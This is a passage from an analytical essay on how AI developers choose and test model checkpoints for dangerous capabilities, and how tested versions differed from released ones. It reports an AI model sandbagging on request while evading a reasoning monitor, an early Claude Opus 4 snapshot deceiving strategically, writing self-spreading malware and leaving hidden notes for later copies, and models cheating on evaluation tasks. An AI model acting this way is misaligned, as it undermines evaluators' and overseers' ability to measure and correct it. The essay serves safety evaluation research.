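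There is some evidence for this view. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that the model might be Critical, so the company can hold a model back when it thinks the risk is high enough. A company can also release a model in stages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the US government asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, and general release was to follow within weeks. A developer could use the time between stages to finish slow tests on the final weights while few people have access.

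However, a developer that waits may see rivals release first, and every fault that leads to retraining restarts the wait. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that what matters is giving developers "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than imposing a fixed delay. That seems right, though it leaves a company under commercial pressure to judge what is enough. The invented developer does have time to repeat its automated tests on the final weights without changing the release date.

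Another argument is about the staff who run the tests under this pressure. Staff who are sure that a model is harmless will rush or skip a tedious test if no law requires it, and outside criticism may not change that. On this view, safety researchers should make tests so easy to run that even a sceptical colleague has no reason to leave them out. Roon's remark about the growing number of system cards suggests that the burden on staff is real.

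Making tests easier to run would help most when developers repeat them on the final weights, because the tests are already built. It would help less when people must interpret the results. For example, METR used its standard software tasks to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if the model's attempts to cheat counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR did not consider any of these estimates robust, and a fully automatic test would have produced only one of them.

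## Choosing which checkpoints to test

By the end of training, a developer may have dozens of checkpoints and can make a helpful-only version of any of them, but it has time to run the slow tests on only one or two. The choice affects how much danger the tests can reveal and how well the results describe the model that users get.

### Helpful-only or safety-trained

Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run a covert influence campaign. The fully trained model refused, so its test didn't show whether it was capable of running one. The helpful-only version took part but fell well short of what an autonomous campaign would need. Anthropic also tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 and ranked it above Opus 5 and slightly below Mythos 5.1, which it could not have done if all the models had refused.

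An easier method is to test the ordinary model and correct its score for refusals, as OpenAI did in the four tests behind Astra's High rating in biology. OpenAI counted refused questions as right, but SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, leaves them out, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). On the 60-question test described earlier, leaving out Astra's 16 refusals would have given it 38 out of 44, or 86%, instead of OpenAI's 90%.

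OpenAI's correction is more cautious, but it counts refusals as correct, so a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI noticed that Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and it attributed the very large jumps in some scores mostly to safety training. The corrected scores are therefore a poor guide to whether ability is growing. Running a helpful-only version on the 16 refused questions would have provided real answers to score instead of assumed ones. OpenAI had such a version, since it used one in harder biology tests, but it published no score from it on these four tests.

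OpenAI ran both versions in most of the harder tests, which concern the Critical threshold. One version did better on the protein test and the other on the coronavirus test. In another test, on predicting how a virus that infects bacteria would evolve alongside its host, the helpful-only version did better, with an error of 12.58 against 13.13 for the ordinary version. OpenAI would have treated an error of 9.40 or less as a warning, so the choice of version didn't change the result, though it might have if the errors had been closer to 9.40.

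A helpful-only version can't show whether the refusals work. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra in several configurations, all with the same underlying checkpoint. One had no biological safeguards. Another had the blocking classifiers switched off, but the model should still have refused by itself. It refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders, whereas earlier pre-release checkpoints from OpenAI had refused all of them. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI sent an updated version that refused every request.

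The configurations with working classifiers had blocked every request throughout, so an ordinary user would probably have received no help. But SecureBio pointed out that an attacker might get past the classifiers, and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. A tester who had only the version without safeguards would have expected it to comply and would have noticed nothing wrong.

Using both versions takes more work than running a second set of tests. The developer has to train the helpful-only version, check that it answers, and secure the weights of a model that will help anyone with anything. This is usually worth the effort for a long task, because one refusal halfway through can end the attempt, and no correction to the score can show how the rest would have gone. For a short quiz with few refusals, it may be enough to test the ordinary model and correct its score cautiously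 by counting every refusal as correct. On a test of troubleshooting published laboratory protocols, this correction raised Astra's score only from 41% to 45%, still well below the expert mark of 54%.

### One checkpoint or several

Testing a single checkpoint is simple, and the result is easy to interpret if that checkpoint is the release candidate. A developer who tests an older checkpoint is assuming that it is typical of the run. Anthropic had reason not to assume this with Claude Opus 4.6, because its snapshots were strong in different fields. In tests where the model worked as an agent, Anthropic also sampled each snapshot several times, because an agent can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next.

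Testing several checkpoints can also show a trend. Suppose the threshold on a hacking test is 50 and three successive checkpoints score 38, 41 and 44. The steady rise suggests that the next few weeks of training could take the model close to the threshold, which would not be clear from the last score alone. Scores of 44, 44 and 44 would be more reassuring, but even a flat trend is weak evidence if the developer is about to begin a new kind of training, such as reinforcement learning on computer tasks.

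Comparing checkpoints may also help with sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test, which helpful-only training doesn't solve. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous subjects, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra had failed on purpose. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch covert sandbagging reliably. A 16-point fall from one checkpoint to the next would at least stand out, though the comparison would fail if every checkpoint sandbagged equally.

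Anthropic looked for sandbagging more directly, in an exercise it called "lightweight". According to a passage of the Opus 4.6 card that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company randomly sampled 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability tests of two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot, and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and low helpfulness.

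Adding a checkpoint to automated tests mainly takes more computing power, and a developer can run the tests side by side. In studies with people, each added checkpoint leaves fewer participants for the others. A study with 60 participants can compare 30 people who use one checkpoint with 30 who use only web search. Splitting the first 30 among three checkpoints would leave ten people for each, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The developer will usually learn more by giving all 30 the same checkpoint.

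### The strongest or the latest

The developer then has to decide which checkpoint the 30 people should use. For a biology study, the checkpoint with the highest biology scores seems the cautious choice, but the latest one has usually had the training most like the released model's.

The strongest checkpoint can be hard to identify. Astra's virology scores were the highest SecureBio had seen, but it scored 61.6% on a test of highly specialised biology, below the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 67.6%. The two models scored nearly the same on a third test, about human pathogens. Two checkpoints from one training run could also rank differently depending on the test, and a quiz may not identify the one that is better at coaching a novice in a laboratory.

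Chance also affects the ranking. On a test of 500 pass-or-fail tasks, the score of a model that passes around 40% has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 2.2 percentage points. Suppose one checkpoint is really a point better than another. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 × √2, or 3.1 points, and the better checkpoint will score higher only about 63% of the time.

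So for a slow test, the latest checkpoint is usually the better choice unless an earlier one scores much higher, say by six points on a test like this. Choosing the latest gives up a small and doubtful gain in caution, but the results are easier to connect to the release. The developer can run quick tests on both checkpoints.

### Including the release candidate

Earlier checkpoints lack whatever later training added, however carefully a developer chooses them. Testing the release candidate as well closes most of that gap, and it also catches plain mistakes, such as a faulty merge or a damaged copy of the weights. OpenAI ran its preparedness tests of o1 only up to a near-final checkpoint, which started the dispute over the model's system card.

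The drawback is that the release candidate comes last, when there is least time. SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much an outside tester can still do. It got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. On 6 November it received updated configurations that were candidates for launch, and it delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. The knowledge tests, the agent tasks and the experts' questioning of the model took less than three weeks in total, but an uplift study would have taken longer.

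A release candidate normally refuses dangerous requests, so testing it runs into the problem of refusals again. A helpful-only version made from an earlier snapshot doesn't fully solve this, because it lacks the latest training. Ideally the developer would make a new helpful-only version from the same starting point as the release candidate and give it all the same later training except the safety training. That takes more time at the end of the schedule.

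### Judging by the highest score

After testing several checkpoints, the developer needs a way to turn the scores into one decision. A cautious rule is to compare the highest score any checkpoint got on each test with the threshold. All the checkpoints come from the same training run, so an ability that appears in one may well exist in the others, where a little extra training or a better prompt could bring it out. The rule also keeps the developer from relying on whichever checkpoint looks safest. OpenAI followed it on a small scale with Astra's protein test, reporting the higher of the two versions' scores in its results table.

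The rule tends to overstate ability, because every score contains some luck and the top-scoring checkpoint is likely to have had good luck. Suppose six checkpoints are equally able and their random errors are independent and follow a normal distribution. The highest of the six scores will on average be 1.27 standard errors above the true level. With a standard error of 2.2 points, that is an overstatement of 2.8 points. The overstatement grows with the number of checkpoints, but more and more slowly, from 0.56 standard errors for two to 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten.

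In practice the errors are not fully independent, because all the checkpoints answer the same questions. If those questions happen to be easy, every score goes up together, and this shared luck doesn't help one checkpoint beat another. Only the luck peculiar to each checkpoint inflates the top score. If *r* is the correlation between the errors of any two checkpoints, the average inflation for six becomes

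1.27 × standard error × √(1 − *r*)

With *r* at 0.5, the 2.8 points shrink to 2.0.

Picking the highest-scoring checkpoint overstates its ability more when the test is small. OpenAI's test of how well models find faults in its research experiments uses only 41 real bugs, and Astra's score of 78.05% corresponds to 32 of them. If each bug is a separate trial, the standard error is about 6.5 points, and the highest-scoring of six equally able checkpoints with independent errors would score about 8 points above its true level on average.

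This error makes safety decisions more cautious, but it can cause false alarms. Suppose the threshold is 50 and six checkpoints each have a true level of 46. With a standard error of 2.2 points, each checkpoint has a 3.5% chance of scoring 50 or more by luck, and the chance that at least one of the six does is 19%. The developer may then build safeguards for a danger that isn't there or, worse, get used to explaining away high scores.

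If a high score on any one test is enough to trigger stronger safeguards, running many tests also raises the chance that a lucky score will trigger them. A developer can limit this by deciding in advance which tests count. The contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the evaluations used to assess each threshold from "additional informational assessments".

Inflated scores are more misleading when people use them to measure progress. In SecureBio's chart of virology scores, four configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra score between about 59% and 62%, although they share an underlying checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the same test, so the newer model leads by about one to four points, depending on the configuration. Comparing the best of several new scores with a single old one would make the improvement look larger than it probably is.

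A simple remedy is to retest the top-scoring checkpoint, preferably on new questions, and use the second result. The checkpoint's good luck in the first test gives it no advantage in the second. The developer should commit beforehand to a single retest, because otherwise it could keep retesting until the score falls below the threshold. It can also reduce the luck in each score by running the test many times. SecureBio ran its virology test at least ten times on each model, which cuts the luck that varies between runs to less than a third of what it would be with a single run, but doesn't reduce the luck of which questions are in the test.

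This correction isn't needed when a single success is enough to show a capability. In ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's hacking tests, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. It has five attempts at each flaw and gets full credit if any attempt lets it run its own code on the target. A program checks the result. If one of six checkpoints succeeds, the developer knows that it can carry out the attack, and averaging in the other five checkpoints' failures would hide that.

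A person still needs to check how a checkpoint got the highest score, because it can do so for the wrong reason. On the biology test where interim checkpoints found a clue in a variable's name, Astra scored 0%. OpenAI did not publish the interim checkpoints' scores, but a developer that automatically used the highest score might have counted skill at reading variable names as skill in biology. The interim checkpoints made the flaw visible, and OpenAI discovered it by reading transcripts.

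### Current practice

Developers differ a good deal in which versions they use and how precisely they identify them.

| Model | Versions in the dangerous capability tests |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Several safety-trained snapshots, several helpful-only ones and the final release candidate |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | An earlier helpful-only snapshot for the human-run biology tests and a helpful-only version for the influence campaign |
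| Claude Opus 5.5 | A helpful-only version for the influence campaign |
| GPT-6 Astra | The ordinary version for the High biology tests, and both the ordinary and helpful-only versions for most of the Critical ones |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, in SecureBio's tests | One checkpoint in several configurations, including one without biological safeguards |
| Grok 4 Fast | A near-final checkpoint with safeguards removed |
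| Grok 4.20 | The final checkpoint unless otherwise stated, before safeguards and in single-agent mode |

Anthropic's list for Opus 4.6 is the broadest in the table. In the summary of the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic treats the model as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2, the company's higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and does not say which version it based that judgement on.

OpenAI is fairly precise about which version of Astra it used in its biology tests. The exception is a test of predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble properly, for which it gives a single score of 0.528 without identifying the version. For hacking and AI self-improvement, it refers to the model only as Astra. The omission matters little for hacking, because Astra reached the highest threshold anyway, but it matters more for self-improvement, where OpenAI placed Astra below High. To rely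 on that reassuring result, a reader would need to know whether it came from the released weights and whether an earlier checkpoint had scored higher.

xAI removed Grok 4 Fast's safeguards before testing it for dangerous abilities. Much of the model's refusal policy is in its system prompt, which is easy to leave out, and the input filters are separate from the model. But xAI had also trained the model on examples of correct refusals, and it doesn't explain whether it undid that training or only left out the prompt and filters. If it only left those out, some refusals may have lowered the scores.

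The same uncertainty is harder to resolve in xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The results normally come from the final checkpoint, but xAI says those for dangerous abilities come from "before safeguards are implemented", and it counts refusal training as a safeguard. If the tests came before that training, they used different weights from the released ones. If they used the released weights, the model had already learned to refuse, and only outside protections such as the filters were missing. Either choice would be defensible, but the scores would mean different things.

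xAI also offers Grok 4.20 in a mode in which several agents work together, but it ran all the dangerous capability tests with a single agent. A team of agents can divide up a long task and check one another's work, so the single-agent scores may understate what users of the other mode can do. For refusals, xAI tested both modes, and a common type of jailbreak worked on 1% of harmful requests with one agent and 2% with several.

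The Swiss developers of Apertus 1.5 let outsiders choose which checkpoint to test. Their paper, *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), lists manual tests before release on subjects including offensive hacking and weapons capable of indiscriminate harm. The developers also publish the weights from each main stage of training: five versions of the smaller model, from the base model to the final one, and four of the larger. Anyone who accepts the terms of use can run the same test on every version and see at which stage the model gained an ability or started refusing requests. They can also use a version from before the last rounds of alignment training instead of the final model, so a safety test of Apertus has to cover the earlier versions too.

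## How far tested checkpoints have differed from released models

Unless a model's checkpoints are public, as those of Apertus are, outsiders can compare the tested version with the released one only if someone has published results for both, which has happened for only a handful of models. The later version scored far lower in some cases and higher in others, such as o1, whose score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 40.9% to 48.9%.

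Late training is only one possible reason for such a gap. The testers may also have given one version more computing power or better tools, or changed the questions. Measuring the effect of that training requires accounting for these differences first.

### Later versions that scored higher

The problem dates back at least to GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. Before the release, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 could gather resources, copy itself to new computers and avoid shutdown, and found it ineffective. But OpenAI wrote in the GPT-4 system card that the testers did not have the final version and could not train the model further for these tasks. OpenAI added that the final version had improvements in some of the areas that limited the earlier ones, including better problem-solving and a longer context, which is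 the amount of text a model can take in at once. The final version was therefore probably better at these tasks than the tests suggested, but OpenAI gave no scores for either version, so the card doesn't show by how much.

A much clearer comparison dates from 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model attacks from a foothold inside. "The Last Ones" imitates a company's network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the full 32-step attack. "Cooling Tower" includes the kind of technology that controls industrial equipment.

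According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 of the 32 steps, and never completed Cooling Tower. AISI later received a newer checkpoint of the same model, and its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt in both rounds and mentions no change in the tools. This is the cleanest published comparison because only the weights are known to have changed.

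With so few attempts, luck could explain part of the rise. If the two checkpoints were equally able and each had ten attempts at each range, the newer one would still lead by at least this much about 18% of the time on The Last Ones and 11% of the time on Cooling Tower. Across both ranges, the newer checkpoint succeeded nine times and the older one three times, and chance would produce a lead that large only about 3% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

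AISI doesn't say how the newer checkpoint relates to the model Anthropic's partners were using. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the newer checkpoint was the version the partners had received on 7 April, and some earlier benchmark results came from an early internal checkpoint. If so, AISI's first post, published after the announcement, described a weaker model than the one already in use. AISI had called the model in that post simply Claude Mythos Preview.

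This confused a public argument about whether Anthropic had exaggerated. Sceptics pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on many hacking tests. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, level with the early checkpoint but well behind the newer one. Epoch AI's index, which combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, put the April version about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. It put GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead, and the early Mythos checkpoint very close to GPT-5.5. On these figures, the gap between the two versions of Mythos Preview was equal to four or five months of progress at the trend rate.

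That estimate is rough. The 90% range is 3 to 13 months for the April version's lead and 1 to 5 months for GPT-5.5's, so the two overlap. The two Mythos versions were also tested on different sets of benchmarks. Since the index includes results from The Last Ones, it doesn't independently confirm what AISI found there.

AISI's positive findings about the early checkpoint held up better than its negative one. It had concluded that the model was "at least" able to attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, and a stronger version could only reinforce this. The model's failure on Cooling Tower turned out to be temporary. AISI had warned against reading much into that failure, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary computer network rather than the industrial part.

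Other tests would have missed the improvement. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a better version could not have scored higher on them. METR had nearly the same problem with its software tasks. On 8 May 2026 it added a result for "Claude Mythos Preview (early)" to its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In August the page still had no result for a later version.

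METR also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and found no difference between them. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another three days later, which OpenAI confirmed on 11 November as the final one. According to its report, METR gave both versions two programming jobs that it thought would each take a skilled person more than 20 hours: a program that tells the user when and where to look at the stars, and a text-based adventure game. The early version failed all three attempts at each job, and the final version failed both of its attempts at each.

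This is weak evidence that nothing had changed, because the jobs were so hard that a modest improvement might not show. Even with a one-in-five chance of success on each attempt, the final version would have failed all four attempts 41% of the time.

METR also estimated that the final version could complete tasks about 2 hours 40 minutes long half the time. The 95% range for that length was 75 minutes to almost six hours. METR published no such estimate for the early version. Even with a range this wide, METR could have compared the two versions more precisely than it could measure either one, because much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and versions tested on the same tasks share that uncertainty.

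The same episode shows that a score can be wrong even when testers have the right weights. On 12 November, OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the results from the final checkpoint and that METR should ideally rerun the evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days after that warning. Except where it clearly refers to the early checkpoint, METR relied on results collected after the warning.

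### OpenAI's o3 and its preview

The best-known case in the other direction is OpenAI's o3, which the company showed in a preview version in December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025. Outsiders can compare the two versions on a puzzle benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. Neither measures a dangerous ability, but a developer relying on the preview's scores in a safety test would also have had to work out how much of the drop in scores came from the model itself.

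ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark run by the non-profit ARC Prize, consists of puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. On a partly private set of 100 tasks, o3-preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% when ARC Prize lifted the limit. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released o3 scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium.

The fall from 76% to 53% is too large to be luck, since the standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 6.6 points. Missing answers don't explain it either. At its medium setting, o3 returned only 93 of the 100 results, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, but the score would have been only 60% even if all seven had been right.

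The results at the high setting are harder to judge. o3 returned results for only 37 tasks and got 82% of them right, or about 30 tasks. Its score on the full set could therefore have been anywhere from 30% to 93%, a range that includes the preview's 88%. ARC Prize expected the true figure to be well below 82%, because o3 tended to finish the easier tasks first. Nobody got a usable score for the released model at the high setting, which would have been the most comparable with the preview's best score.

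OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, so the weights had changed. Users of the released model also did not have access to the computing power behind the preview's scores. OpenAI had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training. It had not trained the released o3 directly on the benchmark, and had tuned that model for chat and other products.

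Results on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark created by Epoch AI, give a better idea of how much the computing power mattered. In December 2024, most rival models solved about 2% of the problems. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that o3 could solve more than 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a great deal of computing power used on each answer. Epoch AI tested the released o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. According to an article carried by BusinessGhana, OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch AI's result.

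Let *A* be the preview's score with a great deal of computing power, *B* its score with less, and *C* the released model's score. The total fall is

*A* − *C* = (*A* − *B*) + (*B* − *C*)

For FrontierMath, *A* is about 25 and both *B* and *C* are about 10, so the first bracket, the effect of computing power, is about 15 points and the second is close to zero. This assumes that the lower December score came from the same model working with less computing power, which seems to be what OpenAI meant.

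Even then, the second bracket combines a change in the model with a change in the benchmark. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* points out that FrontierMath changed between December and April. If the new problems were easier and the released model was slightly worse, the two effects could have cancelled out. So the figures suggest, but can't establish, that the new weights made little difference on this benchmark.

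The same sum works less well for ARC-AGI-1, where *A* is 88, *B* is 76 and *C*, the released model's best full result, is 53. Extra computing power accounts for 12 of the 35 points between *A* and *C*, which leaves 23. But users of the released model could not choose the preview's limited setting, so part of the 23 points also comes from computing power. The rest comes from the new weights, including the loss of whatever the preview had gained from training on the benchmark. ARC Prize tested the preview on tasks that OpenAI had presumably not trained it on, but practice with hundreds of similar puzzles would still have helped.

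If these had been hacking tests, a developer who relied on the preview would have erred on the side of caution. But not all of the fall would have been a reduction in danger, because a limit on computing power per answer does little to stop someone who can run the model repeatedly and check the results. If the released model succeeds at an attack on 10% of attempts, for example, someone who makes 12 independent attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

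Tests of the preview could also have understated the released o3's danger in biology, because the preview handled only text and the released model could also work with images. One of OpenAI's biology tests for o3 consists of 350 virology questions that draw on both images and text, so a text-only checkpoint could not have taken it as intended. The same checkpoint can therefore do better than the released model on one test and worse on another.

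The purpose of the preview probably explains some of the gap. OpenAI was showing its new model at its best, so it had good reason to spend heavily on each answer. In April 2025, Meta also admitted to promoting benchmark scores from a model version that developers could not get. Companies have no such incentive in a dangerous capability test, where a high score can mean more safeguards and a later release. So scores from a launch event are more likely to be too high than scores from a safety test.

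### Behaviour and the early Claude Opus 4

A model's behavioural tendencies can change more abruptly than its abilities, because developers test behaviour partly in order to change it. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes specialists passing their findings to the team training the model so that later versions would behave better. If later versions do behave better, the earlier test results no longer describe the model's behaviour.

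The most striking example is an early snapshot of Opus 4 tested by Apollo Research. Apollo gave the model a goal and put it in situations where it could pursue that goal by deception or sabotage. The snapshot deceived people strategically more than any other leading model Apollo had studied. In some runs it tried to write self-spreading malicious programs, forged legal documents or left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice, but it still advised Anthropic not to release the snapshot, even for use inside the company.

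Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed it to a broader fault. Early versions of Opus 4 were too ready to obey harmful instructions in the system prompt, partly because Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Anthropic corrected the fault with further training, repeated several related tests, and concluded that the training had also dealt with the behaviour Apollo had found.

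That explanation is plausible, since Apollo's scenarios relied on instructions that pushed the model towards a goal. But Anthropic didn't publish a repeat of Apollo's tests on the released model, so it is unknown how far the rate of deception fell. Even repeating those scenarios might have overstated the improvement, because a model can learn to behave well in one kind of situation without behaving better elsewhere. New scenarios from the same testers would have been more convincing.

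Anthropic treated the snapshots' ability scores differently. It kept a high score even if a later version had done worse, and it compiled the scores from every snapshot in a report to its chief executive, its board and the other people overseeing the decision. It then released Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Both choices make sense because Anthropic had deliberately trained the deceptive behaviour out of the model, but had no reason to think that later training had removed a dangerous skill that one snapshot had shown.

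Behaviour can also change late in training, including for the worse. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without the blocking classifiers, the model refused 2.1% of requests for help evading DNA screening. An updated version refused them all, so the published refusal rate rose by almost 98 percentage points within three weeks. No published pair of ability scores differs by nearly that much. A developer could have accidentally made the opposite change just as quickly, and an ability test would probably not have revealed it.

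### Why scores rise

AISI doesn't explain what made the newer Mythos Preview better at hacking. Further training may have taught it new techniques or made it more reliable with those it already knew. On a long task, greater reliability alone can produce a large jump in performance.

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of completing each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and a single failure ends the attempt. Its chance of completing the whole attack is

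*p*³²

If *p*, the model's reliability at each step, is 96.3%, its overall success rate is 30%, which matches the early checkpoint's result. Raising *p* to 98.4% gives 60%, the newer checkpoint's result, so a gain of only about two percentage points per step doubles the success rate. This is a rough estimate because real steps vary in difficulty. By this estimate, the early checkpoint would complete 18 steps on average, while AISI counted 22.

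Better tool use is an obvious source of such reliability. In the *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*, OpenAI (2025) attributes the two models' progress on hacking challenges to better tool use and to making use of long attempts. It also credits better instruction following for their progress on a simulated network, where they kept to the objective and correctly ran complicated commands over a remote connection. Earlier models sometimes failed even to read the partial solution OpenAI had given them.

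Those comparisons are between different models, but the same skills can improve between two checkpoints of one model. Late post-training often targets these skills because customers need them too. For example, a developer would have wanted to fix the early o1's trouble with tools regardless of its own views on cyberattacks.

As with o1, tests of an old checkpoint predict a released model's skill at autonomous hacking less accurately than its factual knowledge, because one badly formed command can waste hours of a model's work.

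The size of the gap may also depend on how many tokens testers let the model use. AISI found that recent models gain disproportionately from higher token limits. Two checkpoints might perform alike with 2.5 million tokens, because both run out before reaching the hard part of the task, but differ widely with 100 million. A developer who compares versions only at low token limits could miss an improvement that an attacker would find by letting the model run longer.

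### Why scores fall

Refusals are the simplest reason for a lower score at release. One of OpenAI's tests consists of detailed questions about five stages of creating a biological threat, from the initial idea to the release of the agent. The helpful-only versions of o3 and o4-mini scored above 20% in every stage. The launch candidates consistently refused every question about operational planning. A developer comparing an early helpful-only checkpoint with the launch candidate would see the score fall steeply, although the model's knowledge might be unchanged.

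Making a model cheaper to run can also lower its scores. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said, in remarks reported by Candid.Technology, that the company had made the released o3 "more cost efficient" and more useful in general than the version it showed in December. A company may save money by quantising the weights, which changes them, or by leaving them unchanged and having the model reason for less time or make fewer attempts at each answer.

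A third possible cause is training for a narrower purpose. Tuning a model for conversation can weaken skills that few customers use, and ARC Prize warned that OpenAI's product tuning had given the released o3 different strengths and weaknesses from the preview. This may partly explain why the smaller o4-mini and o3-mini did better than o3 on FrontierMath. A checkpoint can also have had narrow training of its own, as o3-preview had with the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Its score then overstates its general ability, so a later version without that training will seem to have become less capable in general.

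A lower score at release is therefore weak evidence that the model has become less dangerous. Someone who steals the weights can train away the refusals and pay for more computing power. Only a real loss of skill would limit what that person could do, and even a lost skill may come back with a little training. A higher score at release is easier to interpret. If the tests are sound and the difference is too large to be luck, the released model can do more than the checkpoint did.

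### How selective the cases are

The published comparisons vary a great deal in quality. In the table, "later" means the released version unless the last column gives another.

| Model and test | Earlier version | Later version | Time between versions | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, autonomous replication | Ineffective | Improved in relevant skills, no score given | Not published | Longer context |
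| o1, SWE-bench Verified | 40.9% | 48.9% | Not published | The later score is from an update 12 days after release |
| o3, ARC-AGI-1 | 76% and 88% | 41% and 53% | About four months | Much less computing power, no direct training on the benchmark |
| o3, FrontierMath | Over 25% | About 10% | About four months | Less computing power, changed problems |
| Claude Opus 4, deception and sabotage | Apollo advised against release | No published repeat | Not published | Anthropic had corrected a fault in training |
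| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, two long programming jobs | 0 of 6 attempts | 0 of 4 attempts | 3 days between deliveries to METR | Possible bug in the final checkpoint's first results |
| Claude Mythos Preview, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 attempts | Not published | None known; Epoch AI identifies the later version as the one partners received |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Cooling Tower | Never completed | 3 of 10 attempts | Not published | As above |
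| GPT-6.2 Astra, refusals on DNA screening | 2.1% | 100% | Under three weeks | The later version is an updated one from before release |

All of these models come from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies must have many more pairs of scores than they have published. Anthropic generally repeated all its tests on each snapshot of Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, but the results in the card are from the final models unless otherwise stated. OpenAI ran automated tests on intermediate checkpoints of o3 and o4-mini and again on the launch candidates, but did not present the two sets of results side by side.

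Outside testers sometimes have several versions of a model, but their results may not be reported separately for each one. People who attacked the image features of o3 and o4-mini worked with multiple checkpoints of each model, and OpenAI grouped each model's checkpoints together when it reported which models seemed safest. OpenAI also gave outside evaluators both early checkpoints and launch candidates. METR's published estimate that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half came from an earlier checkpoint, and the system card gives no estimate for the launch candidate.

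The public cases are probably not typical. The fall in o3's scores attracted attention because OpenAI had advertised the higher ones, and AISI drew attention to the newer Mythos Preview because it did something no model had done before. Few people would write about two checkpoints that scored nearly the same, so the usual difference is probably smaller than the table suggests.

The published cases are also biased in the other direction, because a developer that finds a sharp rise after making its safety decision has little reason to publish a figure that casts doubt on that decision. Outsiders can't tell how often this happens, so they can't correct for it. Because there are also so few cases, readers can't use the table to estimate an average difference or a safety margin to add to a checkpoint's score. Estimating either would require scores from a whole series of checkpoints, including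 those with uninteresting results.

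## What published training runs show about late changes

Developers of fully open models publish their intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can measure what each part of training added. The newest such run is Apertus 1.5, from October 2026. A month earlier, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) released six checkpoints of a smaller model with the *Instella-MoE Technical Report*. The Allen Institute for AI released every intermediate checkpoint of OLMo 3, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for each stage. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores for three intermediate checkpoints of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

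Researchers who study only pre-training have more models to choose from, including Pythia and two LLM360 models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) uses these along with OLMo 2 and 3, but covers at most the first trillion tokens of each run, while OLMo 3's run continued to about six trillion.

### Variation between neighbouring checkpoints

Two checkpoints saved close together rarely get the same score, even when the training between them made no lasting difference. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues measured this variation on 30 benchmarks in *Signal and Noise* (2025), a study from the Allen Institute. They took the last 30 checkpoints, saved 1,000 steps apart, from each of four OLMo 2 models of different sizes. For each benchmark, they divided the standard deviation of the 30 scores by the average score.

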